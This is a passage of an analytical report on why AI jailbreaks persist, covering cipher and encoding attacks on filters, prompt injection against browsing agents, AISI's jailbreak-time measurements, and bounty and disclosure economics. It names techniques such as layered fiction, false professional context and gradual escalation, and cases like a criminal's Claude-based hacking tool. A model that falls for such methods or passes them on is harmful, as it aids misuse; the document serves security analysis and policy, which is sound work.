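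Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* presents the result more broadly, as showing that any safety system with less computing power than its model will always have vulnerabilities, though the theorem doesn't establish this for every model. The article also describes an experiment that makes the concern more practical, in which Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues hid requests in a simple cipher that the main models could decode but their filters could not. The attack worked on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Fairoze said it involved no real cryptography. It exploits much the same gap as the Base64 attack Wei and colleagues used in 2023.

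A provider can retrain its filter to recognise that cipher, and an attacker can then look for another that only the main model can read. Closing the gap completely would take a filter about as capable as the main model, which would need a lot of compute to run on every request. A probe may narrow the gap with less compute, because the main model has already decoded the request by the time the probe reads its activations. The theorem gives a reason to prefer such designs, but it doesn't show that they are secure.

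### New abilities open new routes

Even a provider that had closed every existing jailbreak route would have to start patching again when it gave the model a new ability. Engineers train safeguards on the inputs and actions that exist at the time, and a new ability adds more. For example, attackers could not forge reasoning until models had reasoning notes to imitate.

Agents have added many routes of attack. OpenAI lists emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages as places where the agent in its Atlas browser may encounter hostile instructions. A hijacked agent could also do much more damage than a chatbot, because it can do many of the things its user can do in a browser, including sending money and deleting files. Web search has added routes too. Cui told MIT Technology Review that she had persuaded an earlier version of Claude to explain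 how to build a weapon after a search turned up surprising news about how Claude had been used.

If a provider upgrades its main model but not the model that monitors it, the whole system may also become easier to attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the example of an attacker who talks to the main model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't interpret.

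This argument is the least formal of the three, and it depends on providers adding abilities faster than they extend their safeguards. A company could instead hold back each new ability until its safeguards covered it. On this argument, the people who write patches will keep getting new work, but they might still keep up with it.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that have published most about their patches, don't claim that patching will ever stop every attack. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, and writes that the nature of prompt injection "makes deterministic security guarantees challenging". It says it aims to keep making attacks harder. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it predicted that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we can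 never reduce risks to precisely zero", though he is discussing the risks of AI in general.

### Measuring the cost of a jailbreak

Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich who works on language model security, likes the role-confusion paper but thinks providers' combination of training and monitoring "works pretty well". He told MIT Technology Review that "leading models are much harder to prompt-inject now", but that this might not be enough for highly sensitive uses. His judgement is about prompt injection, and it agrees with Kurakin and colleagues' finding that older injections had mostly stopped working on leading models.

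The best measurements of jailbreaks come from AISI, which attacks models in cooperation with the companies that make them. By December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. AISI reports that the forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide. But the time its experts needed varied enormously. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of AISI's red team, gives some of the figures below.

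| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

AISI's claim that the effort rose about 40-fold comes from the first row. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, but the experts had to find a new one for the seven-hour attack. AISI expects a novice would have needed far longer.

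A 40-fold rise in six months is a large improvement, but it compares only two models, and the institute doesn't say the same company made both. Since recent models from different providers can differ by a factor of ten, some of the increase may reflect a difference between companies rather than progress over time. Davies also calls attack time a rough measure. It depends on who is attacking and what they already know.

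### Why some models are harder to attack

AISI found only a weak relationship between models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.097), even though smarter models might be expected to be safer because they should better recognise what an attacker is trying to do. Davies describes the trend as slightly positive and far too small to explain the 40-fold difference.

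The institute attributes most of the difference to the effort companies put into developing and testing their defences, such as separate classifiers and extra safety training. It published no figures on what companies spent, so this is partly a judgement from having worked with them. The second row of the table is good evidence for it. The biological jailbreak took about 30 times as long as the one for another forbidden subject. A classifier that covers only biology can explain that gap, but general capability can't, because the model is equally capable in both cases.

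Investment may protect against some kinds of misuse better than others. AISI suggests that misuse is easier to defend against in areas with few legitimate uses, because the provider can block more without getting in the way of ordinary users. Cybersecurity has many legitimate uses, as the complaints about Fable 5 showed.

Results from 2026 are consistent with this, although they come from different tests. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to build a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours, according to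 a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and put fixes in place, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

In July 2026 FAR.AI, an outside tester, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading released models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300.

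The $14,000 is a minimum for the attacks that FAR.AI tried, and a better attack might cost less. AISI's experts had needed only hours to jailbreak earlier versions of GPT-5.6, and a few hours of an expert's time would normally cost well under $14,000. OpenAI had patched those attacks by launch, which may be one reason the released model held up better. The large gap between providers is less likely to be a result of how the tests were run, since FAR.AI tested all four under identical conditions.

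### How patching speed changes the cost

The time needed to find a jailbreak is only part of what an attacker pays, because a patch may force them to find another one. If a new jailbreak takes *C* hours to find and works for *T* days before the provider patches it, continuous access costs the attacker

*C* / *T* hours of work per day

In AISI's comparison, finding a jailbreak took 10 minutes in one case and seven hours in the other. Anthropic estimates that it can often adjust a classifier within one to ten days. If a jailbreak takes 10 minutes to find and works for ten days, the attacker needs one minute of searching per day of access. If it takes seven hours to find and works for one day, the attacker needs seven hours per day of access, or 420 times as much. The effects of faster patching and stronger safeguards therefore multiply, which is a good reason to keep patching even if attackers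 can always find new jailbreaks.

The calculation favors the provider because it assumes that the provider notices every jailbreak as soon as an attacker starts using it, and that each new jailbreak is as hard to find as the last. But an attacker whose jailbreak has just been patched usually has a good idea of where to look for the next one. AISI also expected further methods like those it had reported for GPT-5.6, which suggests that variants may be easier to find.

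Attacks can also come to require less effort. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, the institute's own attackers developed more sophisticated methods, and that the field was "a long way from cracking it". In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Providers can use such tools, as with GPT-Red, to find weaknesses first, but automation makes the hours an expert needs a less reliable guide to how much effort an attack will take.

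The evidence supports the claim that patching makes jailbreaks harder and more expensive for casual attackers, on the subjects that the most careful companies defend best. Seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle to someone who has never jailbroken a model, but neither that nor a $14,000 expense is much of an obstacle to a government or an organised criminal group.

AISI argues that safeguards can be valuable even if they only delay misuse. It uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when attackers can easily use it. During that time, defenders can use the same capability to protect themselves, and governments can prepare. On this view, a patch only has to last long enough for defenders or governments to make use of the delay.

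### Holding back the release

A provider that doubts its patches will suffice can also withhold a new model until its safeguards improve. Anthropic did this in November 2026, when Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse were better. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the aim was for safety and security measures to keep pace with development. AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026) described the extra testing and hardening as a way to make the models more difficult for bad actors to misuse.

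This reverses the choice Anthropic made in June, when it released Fable 5 without waiting for a more precise biology classifier. Under that approach, attackers get access on the same day as everyone else, and the provider learns about many weaknesses only after the model is in use. A pause gives engineers time to fix the weaknesses they and their testers find, before outsiders can exploit them.

The pause makes legitimate users wait for a better model. The provider also misses out on the attacks and complaints that a public release would bring, which are some of its best material for improving a classifier. Models that are already public still need patches. The pause covers only one company, and Amodei rejects a halt to AI development itself as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

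If the arguments against perfect robustness are right, waiting for a filter that stops every jailbreak would mean never releasing the model. To release it, Anthropic will have to decide that the remaining jailbreaks take enough effort to find and allow little enough harm. It faced the same decision before releasing Fable 5, but a single missed jailbreak could do more damage with a more capable model, so the filters have to improve just to keep the risk the same.

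## Why finders disclose, sell or keep a jailbreak

A provider can patch only the jailbreaks it knows about. Its own staff and testers find some, but an outsider who finds one can choose to publish it, report it privately, sell it or use it in secret.

| Choice | Who gains | Who can copy the attack | How soon a patch is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | The finder gets attention, researchers get something to study, and attackers get a free technique | Anyone | Often soon, because the provider can read the post too, but attackers can start at once |
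| Report privately | The provider and potential victims, and the finder if the report earns money or credit | The provider's staff and anyone they share it with | Within days if the provider takes it seriously, otherwise perhaps never |
| Sell | The finder and the buyers | The buyers, unless they get only access to a jailbroken model | When the provider notices the misuse or obtains a copy |
| Use in secret | The finder | Nobody, until someone else finds it | When monitoring catches it or someone else reports it |

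A finder can also combine these choices. In software security, researchers often report a flaw privately and publish it after the fix, a practice called coordinated disclosure. A less scrupulous finder could use a jailbreak for a month and then report it for a reward.

### When keeping a jailbreak pays

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a jailbreak is worth *v* a day to its finder, and on any day there is a constant chance *h* that the provider patches it or someone else finds it, after which it is worth nothing. The chance that it lasts *t* days is (1 − *h*)^*t*, so its expected total value is

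*v* + *v*(1 − *h*) + *v*(1 − *h*)² + … = *v*/*h*

Disclosure pays

*D* = *B* + *R* − *L*

where *B* is the bounty, *R* is the value of the reputation it brings, and *L* is the expected cost of legal trouble or a closed account. A finder who cares only about money keeps the jailbreak if *v*/*h* is greater than *D*.

In an invented example that ignores *R* and *L*, a jailbreak is worth $500 a day and the bounty is $25,000. If *h* is 1/60, keeping the jailbreak is worth $30,000, so the finder keeps it. If *h* is 1/15, keeping it is worth $7,500, so the finder reports it. The two choices are worth the same when the jailbreak lasts 50 days on average.

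The answer is the same if the finder plans to report the jailbreak later. Each day of waiting earns the finder *v* but risks the bounty, at an expected cost of *hD*. That cost is about $417 a day in the first case, less than the $500 the finder earns by waiting, and about $1,667 in the second. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), for example, offered $25,000 only to the first person with a universal jailbreak that answered all five test questions, so a finder who waited could lose the bounty to someone else.

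A provider can therefore make reporting more attractive by paying more or patching faster. Doubling the bounty has the same effect on the finder's decision as halving the jailbreak's expected life. In the first example, either change would persuade the finder to report.

But patches often miss variants, which makes keeping a jailbreak more attractive. If the finder has a chance *r* of quickly repairing the jailbreak after each patch, its value rises to

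*v* / (*h*(1 − *r*))

With *h* at 1/15, a 70% chance of repair raises the value from $7,500 to $25,000, the same as the bounty. A fast patch that is easy to get around therefore does little to encourage reporting.

The model also treats *h* as fixed, although using a jailbreak can expose it. Suppose each use is worth $5 and has a 1 in 5,000 chance of exposing the technique, on top of the 1/60 daily chance that the jailbreak stops working for other reasons. With 100 uses a day, the jailbreak earns about $13,600 in total on average. With 1,000 a day, it earns about $23,100, because the finder fits in more uses before it stops working for those other reasons. No amount of use can bring the average total above $25,000, and that limit falls if better monitoring makes each use more likely to expose the technique.

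The model's most important omission is conscience. Many finders would never use a jailbreak to hurt anyone or sell it to someone who might, so for them *v* is zero and even a small reward is enough. But no bounty is likely to tempt a group that wants to cause harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak language models for help with weapons and attack planning. The model also leaves out the risk of prosecution for criminal use and the victims' losses, which could be far larger than anything the finder earns.

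People can choose whether to disclose, sell or keep a jailbreak only once they have one. The four winners of Anthropic's 2025 public challenge earned about $275 an hour on average, but hundreds of other participants got past the first question and earned nothing. Someone deciding whether to start looking has to consider their chance of winning.

### What the economics of software flaws suggests

Economists and security researchers were debating how to disclose software flaws long before chatbots existed. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a vendor that bears only part of the losses its flaws cause customers. Such a vendor patches later than would be best for society. The threat of publication makes it patch sooner, but immediate publication leaves customers exposed until the patch is ready. In the model, the best policy is generally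 to give the vendor a limited time to patch before the flaw is published.

Rescorla (2005) examined whether finding and publishing security flaws does more good than harm in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it, including many who would never have found it, and they can use it against anyone who is slow to update. This harm is justified if attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, or if each fix noticeably reduces the number of flaws left. Rescorla found little evidence of such a reduction.

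In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's vendor. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after their discovery, and outsiders found only about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical stockpile within a year. The data came from a private group and may not be representative. An exploit that earned $500 a day for 6.9 years would bring in about $1.26 million, so keeping a software flaw secret can be very profitable.

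Jailbreaks probably stop working much sooner, since a provider that learns of one can often patch its classifier within days. Other people may also find the same jailbreak more easily. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques.

Jailbreaks are so numerous that removing one leaves plenty of others, which may support Rescorla's doubts. However, one report can lead to a patch that also blocks most close variants, as the *Rapid Response* experiments showed. Whether reports reduce the supply of jailbreaks therefore depends on how many families of variants there are, which nobody has counted.

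Slow updating is much less of a problem for hosted models. A software company has to wait for its customers to install a patch, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic can change the service for everyone. They can't do this for models that people download and run themselves. But publishing a jailbreak after the patch can still help attackers find a variant that works, while a description of a properly fixed software flaw is of little use against an updated system.

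The analogy between jailbreaks and software flaws is weakest on who is harmed. A software flaw usually endangers the vendor's own customers, who may complain or leave, whereas a jailbreak is used by a customer and often harms a stranger. Honest customers may notice only the harmless requests that the patch wrongly blocks. The gap between the vendor's losses and society's, which is central to Arora, Telang and Xu's model, is therefore likely to be wider for jailbreaks, and the case for outside pressure stronger.

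From 2027, Anthropic will give other companies only 30 days to fix serious software flaws that it reports to them before it may publish, according to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. The deadline is short because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, which means the model's *h* is rising for software too.

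### What the bounty programmes offer

Ordinary security bounties pay for flaws in a company's code and infrastructure, such as one that exposes customers' data. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). Anthropic's ordinary programme supports researchers who want to publish, provided they agree the timing with the company, and leaves them free to report similar flaws to other organisations. But as of May 2026, it excluded jailbreaks.

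Bounties for jailbreaks are newer. When Anthropic announced one in August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. By May 2026, its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offered up to $35,000. In July, OpenAI raised its own reward from $25,000 to $50,000, according to *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (2026).

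| Programme | Scope | Maximum pay | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that get detailed information about biological threats | $35,000 | Agreement required, covering even resolved jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber channel | Jailbreaks that get cyberattack help from Fable 5 | None | No agreement, and finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing |
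| OpenAI, bio bounty | Universal jailbreaks that pass OpenAI's biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Agreement required |

OpenAI also has a public bug bounty, described in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026). It excludes jailbreaks but covers prompt injections that make an agent do something harmful or leak private data, provided they work at least half the time. That threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes attacks that would be useful to a criminal. For example, an injection that works one time in ten has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

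The two paid jailbreak programmes cover biology, where the possible harm is greatest. A jailbreak is probably easier to profit from in cybercrime, yet Anthropic's cyber channel pays nothing. In the example above, a finder with no interest in reputation would keep the $500-a-day jailbreak even if Anthropic were certain to patch it the next day. The cyber channel therefore depends on finders who want credit or to prevent harm.

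Its terms suit them better than the biology programmes' terms. Participants in Anthropic's paid programme may say they took part, but they need permission to describe what they found, even after a fix. That greatly reduces *R* for a researcher whose career depends on publications or public talks. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the Amazon report on Fable 5, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement when they might not even get paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also quote a Hacker News user who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought the agreement was "a lot to ask".

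The payment is also uncertain. Anthropic decides which submissions qualify by its own criteria and uses an internal rubric that applicants cannot see. A finder who expects a 50% chance of the full $35,000 and a 50% chance of nothing should value the offer at $17,500, which is less than the $30,000 from keeping the jailbreak in the first example.

Anthropic's confidentiality rule is hard to reconcile with the 30-day deadline it will set for others. A published jailbreak can help attackers find variants, which is a good reason to keep the exact prompts secret for longer than a software flaw. That risk is a weaker reason to stop researchers from saying that they found a universal jailbreak, when they reported it and how long the fix took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping prompts and harmful answers confidential. Researchers could still describe their work in general terms after a fix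 or a deadline, and could warn governments and other affected companies.

Anthropic has published some totals from its bounty testing, including Cunningham and colleagues' counts of attempts and serious vulnerabilities for each classifier design. OpenAI's July announcement doesn't commit the company to publishing results. Without regular figures on reports and repair times, a finder has to guess *h*, and outsiders can't tell whether the larger rewards are bringing in more jailbreaks.

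Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak involving biological or chemical weapons. This overlooks some routes at Anthropic for biological jailbreaks. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a form for universal jailbreaks that get information about biological threats, and the company's May security policy gave an email address for jailbreaks of any kind. But the policy includes no terms for paying finders who email a jailbreak or for letting them publish it, so they disclose the technique without knowing what they will get in return.

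### Legal protection for finders

Searching for a jailbreak usually means asking for things that the provider's rules forbid, so the provider could close the finder's account or even sue. In the model, both risks are part of *L*, and they are greater for honest researchers who use their own names than for criminals with stolen accounts.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A legal safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows established disclosure practice. A technical safe harbour protects such research from account closures. Both should cover every kind of output that the provider's policy prohibits, so that a researcher who tests for fraud has the same protection as one who tests for weapons.

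Their most important condition was that the company should not have "sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith, which Meta and Anthropic had at the time. If the company decides, researchers can be least sure of protection after finding something that embarrasses it, which is when they most need protection. Providers need some way to refuse people who call themselves researchers only after being caught, but an independent reviewer could make that decision.

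Two years later, providers had adopted only part of this. In its May 2026 security policy, Anthropic promises no legal action against good-faith researchers who follow the policy, but it decides who qualifies in its "sole determination". The policy also puts jailbreaks out of scope, so the promise may not cover them. Anthropic does offer something like a technical safe harbour, in the form of a free test copy of the model for authorised attacks, but only to people it accepts into its bounty programme.

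In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues called for standard flaw report forms and rules for researchers, broad disclosure programmes run by providers with legal protection, and a shared system to pass reports to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a system could use tags. Meta might subscribe to reports tagged with one of its Llama models, and a government agency to those tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

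Finders now have some ways to report a jailbreak to more than one company. The reporting tool FLARE-AI can send reports to several companies through the CERT Coordination Center, and Anthropic's cyber channel lets finders report the same jailbreak to other vendors. But the paid biology programmes don't clearly allow a finder to warn a second company.

### Pliny the Liberator holds one back

Pliny the Liberator, whose June claim to have broken Fable 5 was disputed by Anthropic, has usually published jailbreaks. In August 2025 Pliny announced a jailbreak of OpenAI's gpt-oss models just after their release, although OpenAI was running a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbroken on day 1* (2025) contrasts the public post with the private submission that OpenAI had invited. Users can download gpt-oss and run it themselves, so OpenAI could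 not have patched every copy even if Pliny had reported the jailbreak privately.

In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it. A public claim without the prompt still brings the finder attention, and it doesn't give attackers a technique to copy. But it gives the provider very little information for a patch unless the finder sends the details privately. Outsiders can't tell whether such a claim is true, or whether a later patch stopped the attack.

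The Fable 5 suspension had just cut off every user for nearly three weeks over a report about a fairly narrow technique. People who enjoy breaking models and want others to have access to them may reasonably hesitate to publish their next jailbreak. If finders hold back, harsh government responses could reduce the number of jailbreaks that attackers can copy from X, but also the number that providers learn about there.

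### A hacking tool built on Claude

Some finders sell their jailbreaks. In June 2026, ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* reported offers of jailbreaks for Claude models on a Telegram channel. Other sellers keep the technique and charge for access. Red Hot Cyber's *“Jailbreak as a Service” is Coming* (2025) describes criminal AI systems at about €60 a month, including one that ran xAI's Grok model with hidden instructions. At that price, a seller would need over 200 subscribers to earn $500 a day before costs. Selling access makes the jailbreak harder to copy, because customers don't have to see it.

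The best-documented case from 2026 involves a Russian-speaking criminal who goes by Trim. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes research by the security company Cato Networks into Trim's posts on a cybercrime forum. In March, Trim published a guide to six ways of getting Claude Opus to help with malware, including building up a false professional context and returning with a milder version of a refused request. Maor dates the guide to 13 March, but *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) dates it to 31 March.

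Trim gave the guide away to earn trust as a newcomer to the forum. Criminals, like researchers, can therefore gain reputation by publishing. On 21 June Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a product that scanned websites for vulnerabilities and wrote a report in under ten minutes. It used 14 conventional scanning tools, Claude Opus 4.8 for the most serious findings, and another company's model to write the reports.

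Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and was looking for partners to help make money from the tool. Maor calls the product commercially deployed and Mascellino writes that Trim was selling it, but both descriptions seem overstated. Neither reports a paying customer, a test of the tool or a response from Anthropic. Trim itself claimed that one of the techniques worked 90% of the time. Some of the tool's usefulness presumably came from the ordinary scanners.

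Maor also emphasizes Trim's use of instructions adapted from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt, which he describes as the main means of restricting what that model does. The prompt's importance is doubtful, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and lists classifiers, safety training, access controls and monitoring as Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The tool also ran on Opus 4.8, so it doesn't show that Trim had bypassed Fable 5's classifiers.

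If Trim's account is true, techniques Trim published in the March guide still worked in some form three months later. Publication leads to a quick patch only if the provider sees the post and acts on it, and criminals may post where few outsiders look. Anthropic could in principle spot the tool's requests in its logs and close the account. But according to Maor, Trim bought a black-market key to Claude for $4, so a closed account would be cheap to replace. It is unclear what happened to the tool after Cato published its research in July.

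### Why a provider may patch quietly

A provider that learns of a jailbreak must also decide what to disclose. A good reason to patch it quietly is that attackers can learn from an announcement where to look for variants. The provider may also want to protect the finder, or another company that has the same weakness and hasn't fixed it yet.

Other reasons mainly serve the company. Providers like to report that their models withstood outside testing, and a universal jailbreak spoils that record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this encourages companies to understate how serious a report is. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, has good contacts at several developers, but those developers still dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Secrecy can also lower a jailbreak's severity score, because Anthropic's draft scale gives no discoverability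 points to a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

Legal liability may discourage companies from even acknowledging a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company's written records of its models' risks could help someone prove negligence. They add that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, though it later backed away from the bill. This shows that OpenAI took liability seriously, but not that fear of liability has led any company to ignore a jailbreak. Ignoring one could also look worse in court than fixing it, especially if the finder kept a copy of the report.

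The Fable 5 case adds a political risk. A government order led Anthropic to withdraw the model over a finding that the company considered minor, and other providers could conclude that it's safer to say as little as possible. Anthropic became more open about cyber jailbreaks afterwards, with a public severity scale and a reporting channel that allows publication. But it needed to persuade the government to trust its safeguards, so it had more to gain from openness than a company that isn't under such pressure.

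When a provider patches a jailbreak quietly, customers who suddenly get more refusals don't know why, finders get no credit, and other providers may stay exposed to the same technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to publish how many jailbreaks are reported for each model, how severe they are and how long each company took to fix them. Those figures would let outsiders compare how quickly companies respond, while giving attackers little help in finding variants.

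## What the cycle leaves uncovered

Reporting a jailbreak to every affected company does not guarantee a lasting fix. The security researcher David Kuszmar reported one called "Inception" in early 2025, and by his account the same prompts still worked on Claude in November 2026.

### The Inception jailbreak

Kuszmar had previously found and reported the ChatGPT jailbreak that relied on confusion about historical periods. CERT/CC, the coordination center that handled the report, published its note 45 days after notifying OpenAI and described the problem as mitigated.

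The Inception jailbreak hides a request in layers of fiction. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. The note also covers a second jailbreak, reported by Jacob Liddle, that affected seven of them. Each jailbreak worked with almost the same wording on every service it affected. CERT/CC considered both low in severity on their own, but thought a weakness shared by so many services raised the risk.

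The note's entries for individual companies give little support to its "Solution" section, which says that various companies provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. Only DeepSeek's entry contains a statement, which calls Inception a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. DeepSeek's status is "not affected", although the same note includes it among the affected services. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X all have the status "unknown". Microsoft, which runs Copilot, has no entry.

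The Inception note doesn't show which companies changed something, what they changed or whether anyone tested the changes. A blank entry doesn't prove that a company did nothing. OpenAI's entry in the earlier ChatGPT note is also blank, even though that note quotes an OpenAI spokesperson. X also had little time to respond, since CERT/CC notified it 17 days before publication, compared with 50 days for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

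In *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, a July 2026 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Kuszmar (2026) described several such weaknesses that worked on nearly all major models. He called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale safety research. *Anthropic* (2026), a report from the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, counts seven jailbreaks in his work with CERT/CC. The models gave him recipes for petrol bombs and methamphetamine, and advice on building a uranium enrichment plant. Two of the seven worked on Claude, and he reported both to Anthropic, which described them as "resolved".

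A few days before Anthropic's stock market debut, Kuszmar tried Inception on Claude again, and exactly the same prompts worked. Matthews (2026) dates the debut to 19 November 2026, almost 19 months after the CERT/CC note, in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*. Kuszmar also complained that Anthropic had not answered his reports, and he argued that even the most basic blocklist would have stopped the attack.

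This is one researcher's account of his own test. A blocklist would be a poor patch because attackers can reword their prompts, but the same prompt is the easiest attack to stop, so a fix that fails against it either never worked or has since disappeared. Anthropic has replaced its models several times since April 2025, and a later model may lack a fix that was trained into an earlier one. "Resolved" may also have meant only that staff had finished dealing with the report. Or Anthropic may have decided that the answers were too widely available to matter, but then it could have told Kuszmar so.

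The case also shows that one company's patch does little for the others. CERT/CC could send the same report to all of them, but each had to make its own fix, and a classifier trained at Anthropic doesn't protect Grok. Even two services offering the same model can differ, as OpenAI's and Microsoft's did in how they handled prefill on GPT-4o.

### Reports that get no answer

Providers sometimes miss jailbreaks that are posted publicly, where attackers can find them. In *Dark LLMs* (2025), Fire, Elbazis and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tested a jailbreak that had been on Reddit for more than seven months and found that many leading models were still vulnerable. They then developed it into a universal jailbreak, which worked on nearly every model they tested and got answers to almost any question.

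The paper doesn't name the models that failed, and it gives no success rates or rules for judging an answer. So it is reasonable evidence that a known technique can go unpatched for months, but it doesn't show which companies were slow or how dangerous the answers were. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. The jailbreak was hardly hidden, though. Fire and colleagues report that one Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT had about 141,000 members.

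Researchers reported their universal jailbreak to several providers, both through bug bounties and directly. Several never replied. Others answered that jailbreaks were outside the scope of their bounties and suggested other channels. Landymore, in *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models*, concluded that the companies didn't care. The result for the finder is much the same whether or not that is true, but the replies are weak evidence for it, because a security bounty pays for faults in code and the people running it may not handle jailbreaks.

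Anthropic and OpenAI have since set up programmes for some jailbreaks, but a finding that fits none of them can still go unaddressed. ClawdBytes' *Cross model context inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* (2026) summarises an unconfirmed account by a researcher named Malinor, who reported a flaw through four Anthropic channels in the first week. Only one produced a reply, which treated the finding as a product suggestion. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, 58 days into the process, and according to Malinor the flaw was still there. Malinor reported it again three days later and received no reply.

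If the account is accurate, the lack of a reply is harder to excuse than the lack of a fix. Much of the new model's training may have been finished before the report arrived, so a change to the model might have had to wait for the next version. But a reply would have taken minutes, and Anthropic has said it can often adjust a classifier within ten days.

Ordinary software has similar delays. Matthews describes dozens of flaws that the firm Alt Security found in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Fixes were available for the five flaws the firm had publicly identified, while many of those it had disclosed privately still had none. Publicity may have sped up the fixes, but researchers also tend to wait for a fix before they publish, which would produce the same pattern.

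### Older models still on sale

When a provider puts a fix into a new model, customers who keep using the old one don't get it. Many have good reason not to switch, because a new model can behave differently in a product they have already tested. Attackers can also keep using the old model, and more of 0DIN's known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7 than on its successor.

*Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, October 2026) described a test of Claude Opus 4.6 by *Transformer*, a publication about AI. Paying users could still choose this model, although Anthropic had released several newer ones. After a tip from an anonymous jailbreaker, *Transformer* used gradual escalation to get an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting in the midterms. The plan included three target cities, sample posts, staffing needs and an estimate of the risk of detection.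 *Transformer* used a separate account from its source and got a similar result, so the weakness didn't depend on one user's history.

Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company's usage policy prohibits deceptive political campaigns. Anthropic had also tested newer models against simulated influence operations, and reported that Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 90% of tests and Opus 4.7 in 94%. Those figures don't cover Opus 4.6, as Stokel-Walker points out, so they can't show how much of the problem came from the model's age. Running the same conversation on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 would show that.

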